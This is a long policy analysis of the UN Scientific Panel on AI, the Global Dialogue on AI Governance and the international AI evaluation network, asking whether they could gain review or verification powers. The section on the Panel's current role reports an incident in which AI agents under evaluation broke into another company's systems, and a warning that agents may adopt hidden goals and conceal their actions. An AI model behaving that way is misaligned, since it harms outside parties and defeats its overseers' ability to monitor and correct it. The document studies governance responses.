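# The UN Scientific Panel on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the network of AI safety institutes: could they become standing review bodies?

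## The three bodies and what review and consultation mean

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Nine countries and the European Union had launched an international network of government AI institutes outside the UN in November 2024. The Panel assesses research, the Dialogue hosts discussion, and the network's members work out how to test AI models. None of the three can examine what a state or a company does, or require anyone to answer questions.

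Could bodies set up to assess and discuss AI later come to examine conduct and handle one state's concerns about another? The General Assembly may decide the future of the two UN bodies at a review in September 2027. People use "review", "consultation" and "verification" loosely, but a body can do one of these without being able to do the others.

### The Panel, the Dialogue and the Network

The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the idea to an advisory body on AI that reported to the UN Secretary-General and concluded that international discussions lacked a shared factual basis. Governments promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, and settled its terms in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and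 functioning* (2025), or Resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected as Co-Chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Panel issues one summary report a year, along with thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single subject. Its work has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can tell governments what the evidence is but not what to do about it. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may address military AI.

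The Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting of up to two days, open to all member states and to companies, academics and civil society groups. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary that governments neither negotiate nor adopt. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia did this in 2026. Their successors for 2027, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must also hold talks among governments to seek "common understandings" on the priority areas for international AI governance.

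The third body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name in December 2025, along with Britain's new role as coordinator. The name no longer includes "safety", and the stated purpose is now the science of measuring what advanced AI can do. The ten members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union as a bloc, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. Members have tested models jointly, and in July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes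 the document as guidance for outside evaluators on matters such as how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and draw out the full ability of a model under test.

### What a UN resolution can do

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Its resolutions are recommendations, which, according to the UN's guide to decision-making, do not legally bind member states. A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that consent to it. According to the *Soft law* entry in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, precise recommendations can still have an effect, but the vague language that states accept to reach agreement often creates no obligation.

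The Assembly has more control over the UN itself. It approves the budget and, according to the UN's account of its powers, can create any subsidiary organs it thinks necessary. It can therefore set up a panel and tell it what to write, but it cannot, by resolution alone, make a government or an AI company open its records to that panel.

Most Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, which means only that no state asks for a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a state can let a text through while putting its reservations on record. If any state requests a vote, the text can still pass by majority. The Panel has been through both procedures. The Assembly adopted the AI resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not request a vote on it, though at the same meeting, according to the UN's account, it requested one on an unrelated text about cooperation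 with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against.

The United States did object six months later, when the Assembly came to appoint the Panel's members in February 2026. It asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's report of the session. Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had reservations about one expert, whom Russia had nominated. Very few states have declared their opposition, but one of them is home to several leading AI companies. The Assembly cannot compel states to cooperate, and the UN guide notes that states which did not vote for a resolution are less likely to carry it out.

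The 15-member Security Council has different powers. The UN Charter requires all member states to comply with its decisions, according to the UN's page on the Council. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in January 2026 that no other body can legally require such compliance, New Vision's *UN chief defends Security Council as bastion* reported. But the Council creates binding duties mainly when it acts under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace, and any of its five permanent members can block such action. Resolution 79/325 gives the Council no role in the Panel or the Dialogue.

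### Six functions

Scholars have classified the possible tasks of international AI bodies in several ways. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites one survey that grouped 47 proposals under seven headings, including joint research and benefit sharing. Six functions are enough for the narrower question of who may examine whose conduct. They are ordered by how much each requires of the state or company concerned.

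1. Assessing evidence: experts gather what researchers have found and judge how solid it is.
2. Exchanging views: governments and others meet and state their positions, with no duty to respond to one another.
3. Receiving reports: states or companies tell the body, or each other, about their own conduct.
4. Consulting on a concern: a standing procedure lets one party raise a worry about another, which is then expected to answer.
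5. Reviewing conduct: the body has a recognised power to examine, at set intervals or on request, whether states or companies do what they undertook to do.
6. Verifying conduct: somebody checks the facts independently, without having to take the party's word for them.

Arms control has examples of the last four, and several come from the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A supplementary accord of June 1985 gives a simple example of reporting. If one side had certain other equipment running at a test range during the launch of an interceptor missile, it had to notify the other within thirty days and describe the circumstances.

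For consultation, the two governments used the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up under the same treaty. It considered questions about compliance, including situations that might merely look ambiguous, and each side would volunteer the information that either thought necessary for confidence. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and some staff. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), they met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The proceedings were private, which made the exchanges frank, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), an official US account. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, the US Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted the commission staffed quickly so that compliance problems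 would come to light early, but warned that challenging a Soviet action might reveal what American intelligence could see.

By June 1974 the commission had agreed detailed procedures for dismantling surplus weapons. An official US narrative reproduced in *Treaty Between the United States* records that in every case the Americans had raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information resolved the concern. This is one side's account, and at least one later dispute was harder to settle. Draft instructions for the treaty's third five-year review, in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, show Washington still trying to get the Soviet Union to dismantle a radar at Krasnoyarsk that Washington considered a violation. The commission could not impose penalties, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017),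 it kept the two governments in communication when other diplomacy broke down.

The best-known example of review is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Its 191 member states meet every five years for what *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) describes as a formal review of compliance and implementation. The power to review does not guarantee a finding. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, after four weeks of meetings (UN, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The last attempt at agreement failed because of a dispute over how to refer to Iran. The treaty's obligations remain in force, and the members will try again in 2031.

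The International Atomic Energy Agency handles verification under the NPT, and its inspectors check nuclear material and sites. They need the inspected state to let them in, and at the 2026 conference the United States accused Iran of refusing them access and information. The ABM Treaty avoided this difficulty by having no inspectors. Each side used its own "national technical means", such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. The treaty also shows that bodies can acquire more than one of the six functions at once. The two governments had both verification and consultation from the start, so if a satellite picked up something odd, a commissioner could ask about it.

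### Where the three bodies stand

The Panel assesses evidence but does not review companies' conduct. A review measures conduct against an undertaking, and the Assembly attached no undertakings by companies to the Panel's mandate. Nor did it give the Panel any right to demand records. A reader could still easily mistake the Panel's first thematic brief, of 21 September 2026, for a review of OpenAI, because it made pointed findings about a real incident at named companies: AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity, and the graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal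 what they do.

The Dialogue is a forum for exchanging views. The Panel presents its annual report there, but the report covers research, and no state has to report to the Dialogue on itself. The "intergovernmental consultations" planned for 2027 are talks about which subjects matter most. Their name is misleading here because they create no procedure for one government to raise a concern with another and expect an answer.

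The Network's members both assess evidence and exchange views, in a more technical way than the UN bodies. Because they test models themselves, they are probably closer than either UN body to having the practical skills for verification, but they have made no commitment to verify. The Network's guidance advises evaluators and places no duty on developers. This fits Natorski's finding that international commitments on AI up to mid-2025 are non-binding and that states keep the decisive say over them.

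### Permanence is a different thing from power

A standing institution continues without fresh authorisation and has its own staff, budget and procedures. It may or may not have the power to question anybody. The Standing Consultative Commission had a consultative function and was fairly permanent, though each government supplied its own staff. Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) records that the commission concluded its 55th session in August 1997, by which time Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken the Soviet Union's place. The ABM Treaty, which the commission served, was of unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2002 after six months' notice. The NPT conferences have a review function but less permanence, since the treaty has no secretariat of its own and each conference lasts four weeks.

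The Panel and the Dialogue are neither permanent nor able to question a government or a company. The current Panel members' terms end in February 2029, and both bodies rely on voluntary contributions and on UN staff working within existing resources. In 2027 the Assembly could renew them indefinitely, with a proper budget, and still not let them question anyone. It could also give a temporary body a procedure for raising concerns, which states would then have to agree to use. A government that promises to "strengthen" the Panel or the Dialogue might mean either change.

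### Timeline

- 22 September 2024: the General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which promises the Panel and the Dialogue.
- November 2024: nine countries and the European Union launch the Network.
- 26 August 2025: the Assembly adopts Resolution 79/325 by consensus.
- December 2025: the Network meets in San Diego and takes its present name.
- February 2026: the Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members by recorded vote, for terms that start on 12 February.
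- 3 March 2026: the Panel holds its first meeting.
- 6–7 July 2026: the first Dialogue takes place in Geneva, where the Panel presents its preliminary report.
- July 2026: the Network meets in Seoul and completes its first guidance document.
- 21 September 2026: the Panel publishes its first thematic brief.
- 16 October 2026: the President of the General Assembly appoints the Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue.
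- 3–4 May 2027: the second Dialogue is due in New York.
- September 2027: the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact is due, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms.

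## What the founding resolution allows, and who can change it

Resolution 79/325 is four pages long, with a preamble and twelve numbered paragraphs. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. According to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, the negotiations had produced a discussion paper, a first full text known as the zero draft, and four revisions by mid-July. Governments settled some disputes by leaving the disputed point out, so it is unclear whether several things the Panel might want to do fall within its mandate.

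### What the Panel may write

In the UN General Assembly's final wording, the Panel issues "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The words "existing research" restrict the Panel most. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a discussion paper dated 28 February, described a Panel that would scan for emerging developments, give early warnings and "initiate targeted research" on countries' capacity gaps. The zero draft of 19 March still had the Panel "undertaking analysis", which worried business. In its comments, the International Chamber of Commerce wanted a clear statement that the Panel does no new research and only distils what others have found (ICC, 2025). The May revision came close to that, though other parties may have wanted the same thing.

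So the Panel has no mandate to run its own tests on a model or to open an inquiry into an accident. It can write about such tests and accidents once someone else has published on them, which is presumably how its September 2026 brief on the OpenAI incident complies with the resolution.

Negotiators also removed early warning from the text, but the UN's *FAQ* now calls the Panel an "early-warning system", and delegates from Uganda and Indonesia have used similar words. The zero draft listed "capabilities" among the Panel's subjects. The adopted text does not, but the Panel's preliminary report covers them. Apparently, what negotiators removed can return in practice, at least where no government objects.

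Governments care about the term "non-prescriptive". UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Panel's first briefing to the Assembly on 19 June 2026, records Uruguay asking whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Uruguay was speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. China, in its own statement, also hoped for practical recommendations. India wanted strict adherence to the mandate and no policy prescription. Bengio agreed with India, saying that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would soon politicise it. The European Union and Britain asked about cases where the findings plainly point to a need for action. Bengio answered that the Panel brings the evidence and the Dialogue brings countries' values and choices. But nothing in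 "non-prescriptive" stops the Panel from reporting that a company's precautions were poor, and such a finding can hurt the company even without a recommendation.

The resolution gives the Panel the most freedom over thematic briefs, which it may write "as it deems necessary". The Panel chooses their subjects and timing, and the UN secretariat does not review or approve its findings. Ressa told the Assembly that the ideas under discussion included a brief on AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. Such a brief would bring the Panel about as close to a review function as the present text allows. The Panel could ask whether a type of rule works, but judging whether a particular government had kept its commitments would be a much bigger step.

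### Who questions whom

The Panel's Co-Chairs update the Assembly and "hear views" up to twice a year. Only governments ask questions at these sessions. The June session lasted about two and three-quarter hours, and more than thirty delegations spoke. Several had more questions than the Co-Chairs could answer, and the European Union promised to send a longer list in writing.

The Panel's only formal route to unpublished information is paragraph 1(c), under which it may "consult informally with external experts". An engineer at an AI company could talk to the Panel under that clause, but could also decline. Bengio said the Panel might set up a mechanism for consulting experts and others outside it. If the Panel used such a mechanism to question companies regularly, and published which ones had replied, it would have a weak consultative function without any new resolution. Nobody has announced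 a plan to do this.

The founding resolution contains no rules of procedure. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. In February 2026 Britain urged the new members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the result, according to the UN's account of the session. The Panel has made a start by giving every member a final look at the preliminary report and the option of recording a dissent at the end, so that no single member could block the majority. No member used the option. The Panel can evidently make rules for its own work, but this gives it no authority over anyone else.

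### Who chooses the experts

Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people for 40 seats, so the Assembly can only accept or reject the list. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, but company employees can. The zero draft would have let members serve a second term, but the adopted text contains nothing on reappointment or on replacing a member who leaves.

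Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and must keep doing so once appointed. The UN General Assembly's second revision of the text, dated 4 June 2025, only "encouraged" candidates to disclose conflicts, and the third revision made it a requirement. The resolution doesn't assign anyone to check the declarations or say when a member must step aside. It also doesn't require the declarations to be public, although paragraph 11 does require this for donations to the two bodies. Oweke counts four members whose main position is at a large American technology company. According to Ressa, the Panel has filled part of the gap itself with confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents.

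### The dispute over government influence

The argument over appointments was part of a larger one about whether governments should have any influence over the Panel. According to Oweke, who was a party to the dispute, developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a light link through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. Developed countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The public statements on adoption day are consistent with Oweke's account. The Group of 77 (2025) stressed participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework". The UN reported that the European Union's representative put the Panel's scientific independence first.

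The zero draft tried to satisfy both camps with two committees, described in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20. The Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats split equally among the UN's regional groups. The appointed experts would define the research areas, appoint the chairs of working groups and oversee everything the Panel published, while the elected advisers would only contribute.

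The first revision, of 15 May, merged the two committees into a single panel of 40 and moved the governments into a new body, the "Plenary on AI". CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the Plenary as a subsidiary of the Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and give it input. The Plenary would elect half of a 20-member committee that would appoint the experts, and the Secretary-General would choose the other half.

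The proposed Plenary was probably the closest the negotiations came to creating a body that could later have taken on a review function. It would have had no power to examine anyone's conduct, but governments would have met there regularly on AI, and the Assembly could have widened its task by amending its terms. Three weeks later, the second revision replaced the Plenary with an annual session with the full Assembly, and the third revision allowed up to two sessions a year. The developing countries did recover something on nominations. The fourth revision had dropped the phrase about giving "due consideration" to candidates whom member states put forward, and the final text restored it.

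The camps mostly agreed that the Panel's independence also needed protection from large technology companies and from the UN's own agencies, which, as Oweke describes them, compete for mandates and donor money and sometimes lobby governments to get them. Member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so paragraph 10 refers to support from across the UN system. According to the UN's FAQ, the office nevertheless now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies.

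### What the Dialogue can discuss and produce

Paragraph 4 lists seven topics for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity;
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- how different countries' governance approaches can work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

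The word "including" precedes the list of topics, so the Co-Chairs can add others. A delegation could use the sixth topic to criticise the conduct of a named company or government.

Time is a serious constraint because the two days must include a plenary, a segment for senior government figures, the presentation of the Panel's report and the thematic discussions. At the June briefing, the chair allowed each country three minutes. At that length, one statement from each of the 163 delegations that came to Geneva would take just over eight hours.

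The Dialogue's output is a summary that the Co-Chairs draft. The resolution's first revision would have required them to consult member states and other participants on it, but the adopted text dropped that requirement. The ICC had welcomed non-binding outcomes because they would keep the Dialogue out of negotiations over wording. The Co-Chairs can record that several delegations raised a concern about someone, but no government has to accept what they write.

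### Paragraph 8: from a resolution to "common understandings"

Some governments wanted more than a summary, and negotiators changed the relevant clause in every draft. They changed the clause on the bodies' future only once after the zero draft.

| Text | What governments would agree on by the 2027 review | Future of the two bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Nothing beyond the Co-Chairs' summaries | Review in 2027 is mandatory |
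| First revision, 15 May | A declaration on AI governance, for the Assembly to adopt | Review in 2027 is mandatory |
| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance within the review of the Global Digital Compact | Review in 2027 is mandatory |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review | The Assembly "may" decide on continuation |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A negotiated declaration, which companies and others could endorse | The Assembly "may" decide on continuation |
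| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings on priority areas" | The Assembly "may" decide on continuation |

CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the idea of a separate resolution was contentious and describes the retreat from a declaration as the most significant change in the final round. Under the fourth revision of the UN General Assembly draft, the diplomats in charge of the Compact review would have led "intergovernmental negotiations". Under the adopted paragraph 8, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue lead "intergovernmental consultations" instead.

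Paragraph 8 requires the Co-Chairs to hold the talks and aim for agreement, but governments do not have to agree, and the paragraph does not specify what form an agreement would take. Any outcome is "an input" to the review. If governments named a procedure for raising concerns as a priority area, the Assembly or the states themselves would still have to set it up. The paragraph does offer a way to get such a procedure onto the agenda for September 2027.

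### The limit to non-military AI

Negotiators tightened the non-military limit over three drafts. In the second revision, "non-military domain" appears only in a description of the Global Digital Compact. The third revision of the UN General Assembly draft, dated 24 June, added a statement that the resolution itself concerns only non-military AI and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) highlights this addition. The fourth revision extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and that scope did not change afterwards.

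The limit to non-military uses is in the resolution's preamble, where the Assembly normally puts background and reasons, rather than in the numbered decisions. A determined lawyer could argue that this makes it non-binding, but in practice everyone treats it as binding. Russia said at the June briefing that the Panel's work should concern purely non-military uses, and Bengio replied that the Panel had left out military applications because its mandate required it.

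Bengio also noted that the line between military and civilian AI is not always clear, since AI that finds flaws in software can help criminals and terrorists as well as armies. The Panel covers those civilian dangers. The resolution excludes AI "for military purposes" but does not define the phrase. So the Panel can study a frontier AI model that a company sells to the public, but not how an army uses it. Any review function that the Assembly built on this resolution would have the same exclusion unless the Assembly also changed the preamble. The arms control bodies that people cite as models, by contrast, dealt only with military conduct.

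### Paragraph 12: what happens if the Assembly does nothing

Until June 2025, every draft of the resolution required the Assembly to review the two bodies in 2027. The third revision replaced this requirement with an option. Under the present wording, the continuation of their terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" at the Compact review.

If the Assembly takes no decision, the better reading is that both bodies carry on. The resolution "establishes" them without an end date and has the Dialogue meet "annually". The lack of an end date also weakens the counterargument that "continuation" implies terms that expire unless renewed. The secretariat calls the Panel a "standing" mechanism in the UN's FAQ, but the Assembly has not ruled on this.

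The Dialogue could continue more easily than the Panel. The President of the Assembly appoints new Co-Chairs for each meeting, and since the venue alternates, the 2028 meeting would be in Geneva. Somebody would have to find a UN event to attach it to, because the resolution names host events only for 2026 and 2027. The Panel's members leave office on 11 February 2029, and only the Assembly can appoint successors. One can read paragraph 3 as a standing instruction to the Secretary-General to find candidates, or as a request for the first 40 only. Under either reading, the Panel would still exist in law but have no members until the Assembly appointed new ones.

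The Assembly can amend or replace its own resolution at any session, before or after the review that paragraph 12 sets for September 2027. If it took no action at that review, the mandate would stay as it is, and governments that want a review or consultative function would have to get a new text adopted.

### Legal routes to each function

The Panel can start some work on its own reading of the resolution, but reading it too broadly risks losing the Assembly's goodwill, which the Panel needs to get successors appointed. India and Russia have both insisted on the mandate as written. A new resolution could create a procedure and invite states and companies to use it. Making cooperation a legal duty would require a treaty, and states would then have to bind companies through their own laws.

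| Function | Does the text already permit it? | What the Panel could do by practice | What needs a new resolution or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Yes, under paragraph 1 | Choose bolder subjects for its briefs, including named incidents | Resolution, if the Panel is to do original research or cover military AI |
| Exchanging views | Yes, at the Dialogue and the Assembly briefings | Hold regular consultations with outside experts | Resolution, for a Dialogue longer than two days |
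| Receiving reports | No procedure, but no ban | Accept information that companies or states volunteer | Resolution to invite regular reports; treaty to require them |
| Consulting on a concern | No | Put questions to a company or government and publish whether it replied | Resolution for a voluntary procedure between states; treaty for a duty to answer |
| Reviewing conduct | No | Assess whether kinds of rules work, without judging who complied | Resolution for voluntary reviews of voluntary pledges; treaty for compulsory ones |
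| Verifying conduct | No | Nothing beyond comparing published evidence | Resolution for checks by invitation; treaty for a right of access |

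## The case that the UN bodies can grow into review institutions

A review function would need a new text, and governments would have to want one. Optimists expect the Panel's annual reports and the Dialogue's annual meetings to be enough to create that demand.

Supporters tend to describe the two bodies as a beginning. Spain helped to lead the negotiations, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) calls the resolution that created them a milestone and a decisive step. The Global Solutions Initiative's policy brief *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* calls the resolution "scaffolding" that will hold only if independence, money and links to other forums follow. At the opening in Geneva, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, El Salvador's ambassador called the meeting a point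 of departure, and Estonia's hoped for a "San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told delegates that the Dialogue could not stop after one or two rounds and had to keep connecting norms with practice.

None of these people promised an institution that examines anyone's conduct. The next day Gill called the Dialogue "not a top-down platform", according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, and said AI needed something different from the multilateral model of the 1950s. The strongest case for growth combines their points and goes further than most of them have.

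### From a yearly meeting to a power to review

The argument starts with the claim that a government required to speak about AI on a known date every year must assign an official to prepare, and that this official needs something to report. The yearly date is a fact, but its effect on governments is a causal claim, and they may prepare nothing more than a speech. Joris de Mooij, who follows the process at New York University, argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the 2027 talks will set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes beyond its current mandate.

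Governments can put off discussing what to do about a danger as long as they can dispute whether it exists. The Panel's report weakens that excuse, because 40 experts from every region have agreed on the evidence. Presenting the first report on 1 July 2026, Guterres said that the world was looking to the Panel for an "authoritative reference point", and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Ressa told the Geneva meeting that the report contains the minimum all 40 accept, and that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence. This makes the report cautious, but also hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion.

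A report can narrow disputes about facts, but many of the disputes in Geneva were about values. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three international lawyers, compared the national statements and found no reference to human rights in those of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all invoked international human rights law. Evidence about AI will not settle that difference. But the article found one recurring theme that could produce commitments, which was access to the technology for every country. So if the Dialogue ever reviews conduct, it may start with whether rich countries delivered the computing power and training they promised, and turn to the safety of frontier AI much later.

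The third step is to repeat the questions each year. A delegation that asks a question in 2026 can ask in 2027 what has changed, and a second failure to answer is more noticeable than the first. At a session in Geneva, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, proposed that participants agree on a baseline of good practice so that each yearly Dialogue could measure the field against it. Her co-chair, Costa Rica's representative, said the world had enough principles and needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented".

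This step is the most likely to fail. Participants in the Dialogue do not have to answer questions, and the baseline that Finlay wants does not exist. Governments could just as easily learn from repeated meetings that staying silent has no consequences. The second Dialogue, in New York, will be an early test. The habit will have started to form if the programme sets aside time to ask participants what they have done since Geneva.

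The final argument is the UN's universal membership. For many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue, its value "rests in legitimacy", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*. Outsiders can more easily dismiss criticism as self-serving when it comes from a group of rich countries than when it comes from a forum in which every state has a seat. In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, answered doubts about the UN's mandate by quoting the Charter's commitment to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems.

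In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), however, de Mooij concedes that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes agreement harder. Legitimacy in the eyes of 190 countries also does not give the UN access to laboratories in the other two or three. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues for UN oversight of the companies that build frontier AI. It admits that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in this, but responds that nuclear inspection looked equally impossible in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work.

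Even if all four steps succeed, they will produce only a custom of asking and answering, which the Assembly would still have to turn into a procedure. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) names three obstacles that bear on this last change: lack of funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and the difficulty of enforcement. The third can reasonably be answered, since a consultative function can be useful without enforcement, but the case for growth is much weaker on funding and the rivalry.

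### A council of 40 states

The most detailed institutional design came before the resolution. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, in response to the zero draft in April 2025. They proposed that the General Assembly elect an advisory council of 40 states for three-year terms, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. They also proposed a norm that the leading AI countries would always have seats on the council.

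A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry would sit under the council, along with four working groups. The experts would draft the annual report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 of its 40 states, voted to change it. Any one state could add a footnote of dissent. Final approval would also take two-thirds if consensus failed, so 14 states voting together could block a report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works by consensus, which Morse and colleagues thought too slow for a yearly report on AI.

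This design mainly strengthens one of the six functions, the assessment of evidence. It would also give governments a place to exchange views three times a year. A separate council of AI companies would meet the experts at least as often, and Morse and colleagues expect companies to share more of what they know if the meetings are regular. That would be a modest, voluntary start on receiving reports. But the council would review the wording of a report, not anyone's conduct. Morse and colleagues model the committee structure on the governing bodies of the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, but their design does not include inspectors like the IAEA's.

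The obvious objection is that 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding they disliked. Morse and colleagues reply that the threshold is high and that governments pay more attention to a report they have approved. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, gives them some support in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, arguing that scientific bodies need political legitimacy as well as credibility and "wither" when they lose the balance between the two. The footnotes seem better than the power to amend, which puts the report's credibility at risk for a less certain gain. Footnotes leave the finding intact and require a government that disputes it to do so in writing and under its own name, which is already a small step towards answering questions.

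Four months later, the Assembly chose a panel without any such council. Reviving the idea would take a new resolution and reopen the dispute over government influence. But a council of states that already met three times a year would be a natural place to add a procedure for raising concerns.

### New York University's roadmap

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, start from the Dialogue instead. In their plan, governments would use the first two meetings to build a single negotiated document, the Global AI Governance Roadmap, with six annexes:

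- a common framework for evaluating frontier AI;
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information;
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills;
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI;
- a mechanism to make national rules compatible;
- a paper comparing options for a permanent structure, such as a council, a coordination mechanism among UN agencies or an observatory.

The work would take 24 months, with six for agreeing the outline, twelve for discussions that draw on the Panel's work, and six for drafting and negotiating a text for the General Assembly. A small secretariat would keep the process going between meetings.

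The evaluation annex matters most for review. It would contain shared risk categories, baseline transparency requirements and thresholds at which a developer should disclose information. This would add the function of receiving reports. The two UN bodies now lack a set of undertakings against which somebody could later measure conduct, and the annex would supply one. Governments would decide on the text after companies, academics and civil society groups had contributed.

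The plan includes no measuring and no procedure for one government to question another, and its minimum version consists of "frameworks rather than binding obligations". Camelli and de Mooij are not entirely consistent about avoiding binding obligations, since they also want the declaration on information to create enforceable expectations for platforms and states. They rely on the Panel to validate safety data and define how to test models, but the UN General Assembly asked it only to summarize existing research.

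A harder problem is that governments may not negotiate any of it. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget. If the 24 months began when they published in January 2026, the text would be ready in January 2028, about four months after the review of the Global Digital Compact. They hoped the first Dialogue would secure political agreement on the outline, but it ended with a Co-Chairs' summary, which recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

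A smaller package may have better prospects. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that, before the 2027 Dialogue, countries should work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, tests in more languages and compatible systems for reporting incidents. It called this "minimal viable interoperability". Incident reports would be difficult to compare without a common format, though the format would not make anyone file one.

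### Guterres's baselines and verification

In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres went further than either group of scholars by calling for "common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks". A baseline would be a minimum standard that the most capable models have to meet wherever their developer is based. He also said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account.

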